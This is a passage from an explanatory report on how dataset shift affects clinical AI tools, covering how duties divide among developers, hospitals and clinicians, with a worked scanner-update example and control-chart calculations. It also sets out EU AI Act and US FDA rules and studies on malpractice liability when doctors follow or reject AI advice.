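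"Shared responsibility" can easily mean that everyone assumes somebody else is checking. To avoid this, each task needs an owner, preferably someone who already has the information to do it. The 2021 letter divided tasks between clinicians and the governance committee. Adding the developer gives a division like this:

| | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | State the patients, machines and software versions used in testing | Compare these with its own | Learn the tool's purpose and main inputs |
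| During use | Announce updates and failures at other sites | Monitor the tool and keep a list of local changes | Judge each patient and report odd outputs |
| After a suspected shift | Help find the cause and supply a repair | Decide whether to warn, restrict, repair or suspend | Treat the patient without relying on the doubtful output |
| Answers for | Defects and missing information | Unsuitable use and ignored warnings | Careless treatment, given what they could know |

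### An update that nobody mentioned

Suppose an X-ray machine manufacturer updates the image-processing software on one of a hospital's machines on a Saturday night. The machine takes 100 chest X-rays a day. An AI from a different company normally marks ten of them as possible pneumonia, but from Sunday it marks 25. The AI has not changed, and nobody has told the emergency department about the update.

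If the clinicians are the final check, 20 doctors share the additional flags. Each sees about five X-rays a day from this machine, so each goes from two flags every four days to five. Some doctors dismiss the false flags, and others prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. None of them has much reason to suspect an update. The hospital could blame a doctor who prescribed the antibiotics, but that would not help later patients.

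Dividing the duties creates several better chances to catch the problem. The AI's developer could publish a list of the scanner software versions it has tested the tool on. The hospital's system could then check the version recorded in each image file against that list and warn the imaging department after the first X-ray on Sunday morning. Or the hospital could require scanner companies to announce updates and run a set of stored test images through the new software first.

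If all of this failed, a daily control chart for the machine would have an upper limit of 19 flags:

10 + 3 × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 19

With an average of 25 flags a day, the chart would have about a 90% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. A flu outbreak could also raise the number of flags, so clinicians could still help by telling the hospital that the patients didn't have pneumonia.

The case also shows a gap in the division of duties. The table has no column for the scanner company because it provides neither the AI nor the care. The company may not know that an AI reads its images, and the AI's developer may not know that the scanner has changed. Only the hospital knows that the two products are connected, so even though it wrote none of the software, responsibility for this risk naturally falls to it.

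Suppose the update made the AI miss cases, so that it flagged six X-rays a day instead of ten. The daily chart would be almost useless, because its lower limit is one flag. A weekly chart would normally average 70 flags, with a lower limit of 46. The new average would be 42, so the chart would have roughly a three in four chance of raising an alarm after the first week. Until an alarm, patients would depend on doctors who read the whole X-ray whether or not the AI had flagged it. Better monitoring would shorten this period, but doctors would still be responsible for reading the whole X-ray.

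### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the duties in a similar way. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long dispute by confirming that AI-enabled medical devices can fall into this group as well as under the EU's medical device rules.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

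Article 26 sets out the duties of "deployers", which include hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text. Among other things, a hospital must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them;
- monitor the system according to the developer's instructions;
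- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- suspend the system and promptly inform the developer or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it.

The argument for the clinician as final check depends on clinicians having the skill, time and authority to reject an output. The Act makes the hospital responsible for much of this, so the hospital has failed in its duty if the people overseeing a tool lack the training or support to do so.

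The duty on input data comes closest to covering the scanner update, but it applies only to the extent that the hospital controls the data, and lawyers could dispute how much control it has over software that another company changed overnight. The duty to suspend may also conflict with sensible medicine. In the lactate example, the committee kept the sepsis alert running with a warning because it still caught the patients it used to catch. Whether European law would permit this depends on how serious the shift was, because not every drop in performance counts as a risk in the legal sense.

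None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July, with entry into force three days later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Most clinical tools therefore fall under the later date.

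The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the final duties for medical devices could differ from the present text. It weakens the duty on AI literacy too. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

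### American rules and guidance

The FDA regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. Angus and colleagues report that it has cleared more than 1,200 of them, mostly for medical imaging. But some decision-support tools in electronic health records have been outside its oversight, which is one reason they are widely available.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA made its guidance on this exemption somewhat more permissive. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

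This makes the clinician's ability to check the software a reason to regulate it less. But after a dataset shift, the stated basis for a recommendation can still look sound. A doctor might read that an alert was due to a lactate of 2.7, agree that this is high, and never learn that the laboratory's new test reads 40% higher than the old one.

According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the FDA's frameworks for AI devices increasingly emphasize monitoring after deployment and controlled software changes. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect drift. The request creates no obligations, but it could lead to future requirements.

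Hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Their joint document of September 2025 recommends that hospitals set up formal AI governance, monitor the quality of AI tools after installation, assess them for risk and bias, train staff, and report AI-related safety events confidentially. It is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation. Both this document and the FDA's guidance describe good oversight, but neither requires American hospitals to look for dataset shift.

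### Liability for following and rejecting advice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Whether there was a breach depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide this after hearing experts from both sides. In Germany, a court-appointed expert's opinion often settles it.

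Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people in both systems judge a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. Their 2,808 participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

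| Average rating | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts nonstandard dose | Rejects nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to their judgments. But the study included only 248 physicians, so their result doesn't rule out a difference of up to about 0.75 points in favour of accepting.

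US adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 0.42 points lower when the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose than when it had recommended the standard one. The AI's advice was the only difference. The researchers conclude that malpractice law needn't discourage doctors from using AI. For dataset shift, the result is less reassuring, because it suggests that people judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with a faulty tool, even when they give standard care.

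Experiments on how people judge radiologists suggest the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 study participants saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. In a later experiment by the same group, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag.

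With groups of about 140, that difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts and didn't test cases in which the AI also misses the abnormality. Still, the finding gives radiologists a legal reason to record a first judgement before they see the AI's output, although they would then have to read each scan a second time.

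Patients also react to disagreement between clinicians and AI. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, people imagined receiving lung scan results. Only 47.9% would follow a radiologist whose reading was less worrying than the AI's, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups. In one of those groups, the radiologist's reading was more worrying than the AI's, so patients seem to mind disagreement mainly when the AI's reading is the more worrying one.

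These pressures all push doctors to accept an alarm. Suppose a new ultrasound machine causes the thyroid tool to flag 100 nodules that doctors consider harmless, and two of them are cancer. A doctor who orders biopsies for all 100 patients will probably never be sued over the 98 that were needless. If she trusts her own judgement instead, she spares those 98 patients, but the other two could tell a jury that the AI had found their cancer and she had ignored it. If most doctors choose the biopsies, the hospital's override rate stays low and its committee loses one of the signs that something has changed.

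The hospital could use its monitoring data to reduce this pressure. In earlier work by the group that ran the brain bleed experiments, mock jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates. After a shift, the rates from the vendor's original tests would be misleading, so a doctor would need recent local figures to defend her decision.

*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that a hospital may also share liability if it deploys an untested tool, fails to train its staff or oversees the tool poorly, and that developers can be liable for a flawed system. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian and EU law, distinguishes a radiologist's liability, which requires fault, from liability for defective equipment, which doesn't. Liability is harder to assign after dataset shift, because the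 software may work exactly as it did when the developer tested it. A patient might have to argue that the developer should have warned hospitals about scanners on which the tool hadn't been tested, or that the hospital should have noticed the change.

Few court decisions address these questions, partly because most malpractice cases settle. Doctors tend to expect that they will be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist predicted that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, the doctor would still be at fault because the doctor was supposed to oversee it.

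A hospital's warning about a shift could change who is at fault, because fault should depend partly on what the doctor knew. Before the warning, a doctor who gave fluids because of an inflated lactate result could argue that any careful colleague would have believed the laboratory. After an email telling staff to repeat the test, that defence would be much weaker. A hospital that sends warnings too vague to follow could leave its doctors with more liability and no better way to protect their patients.
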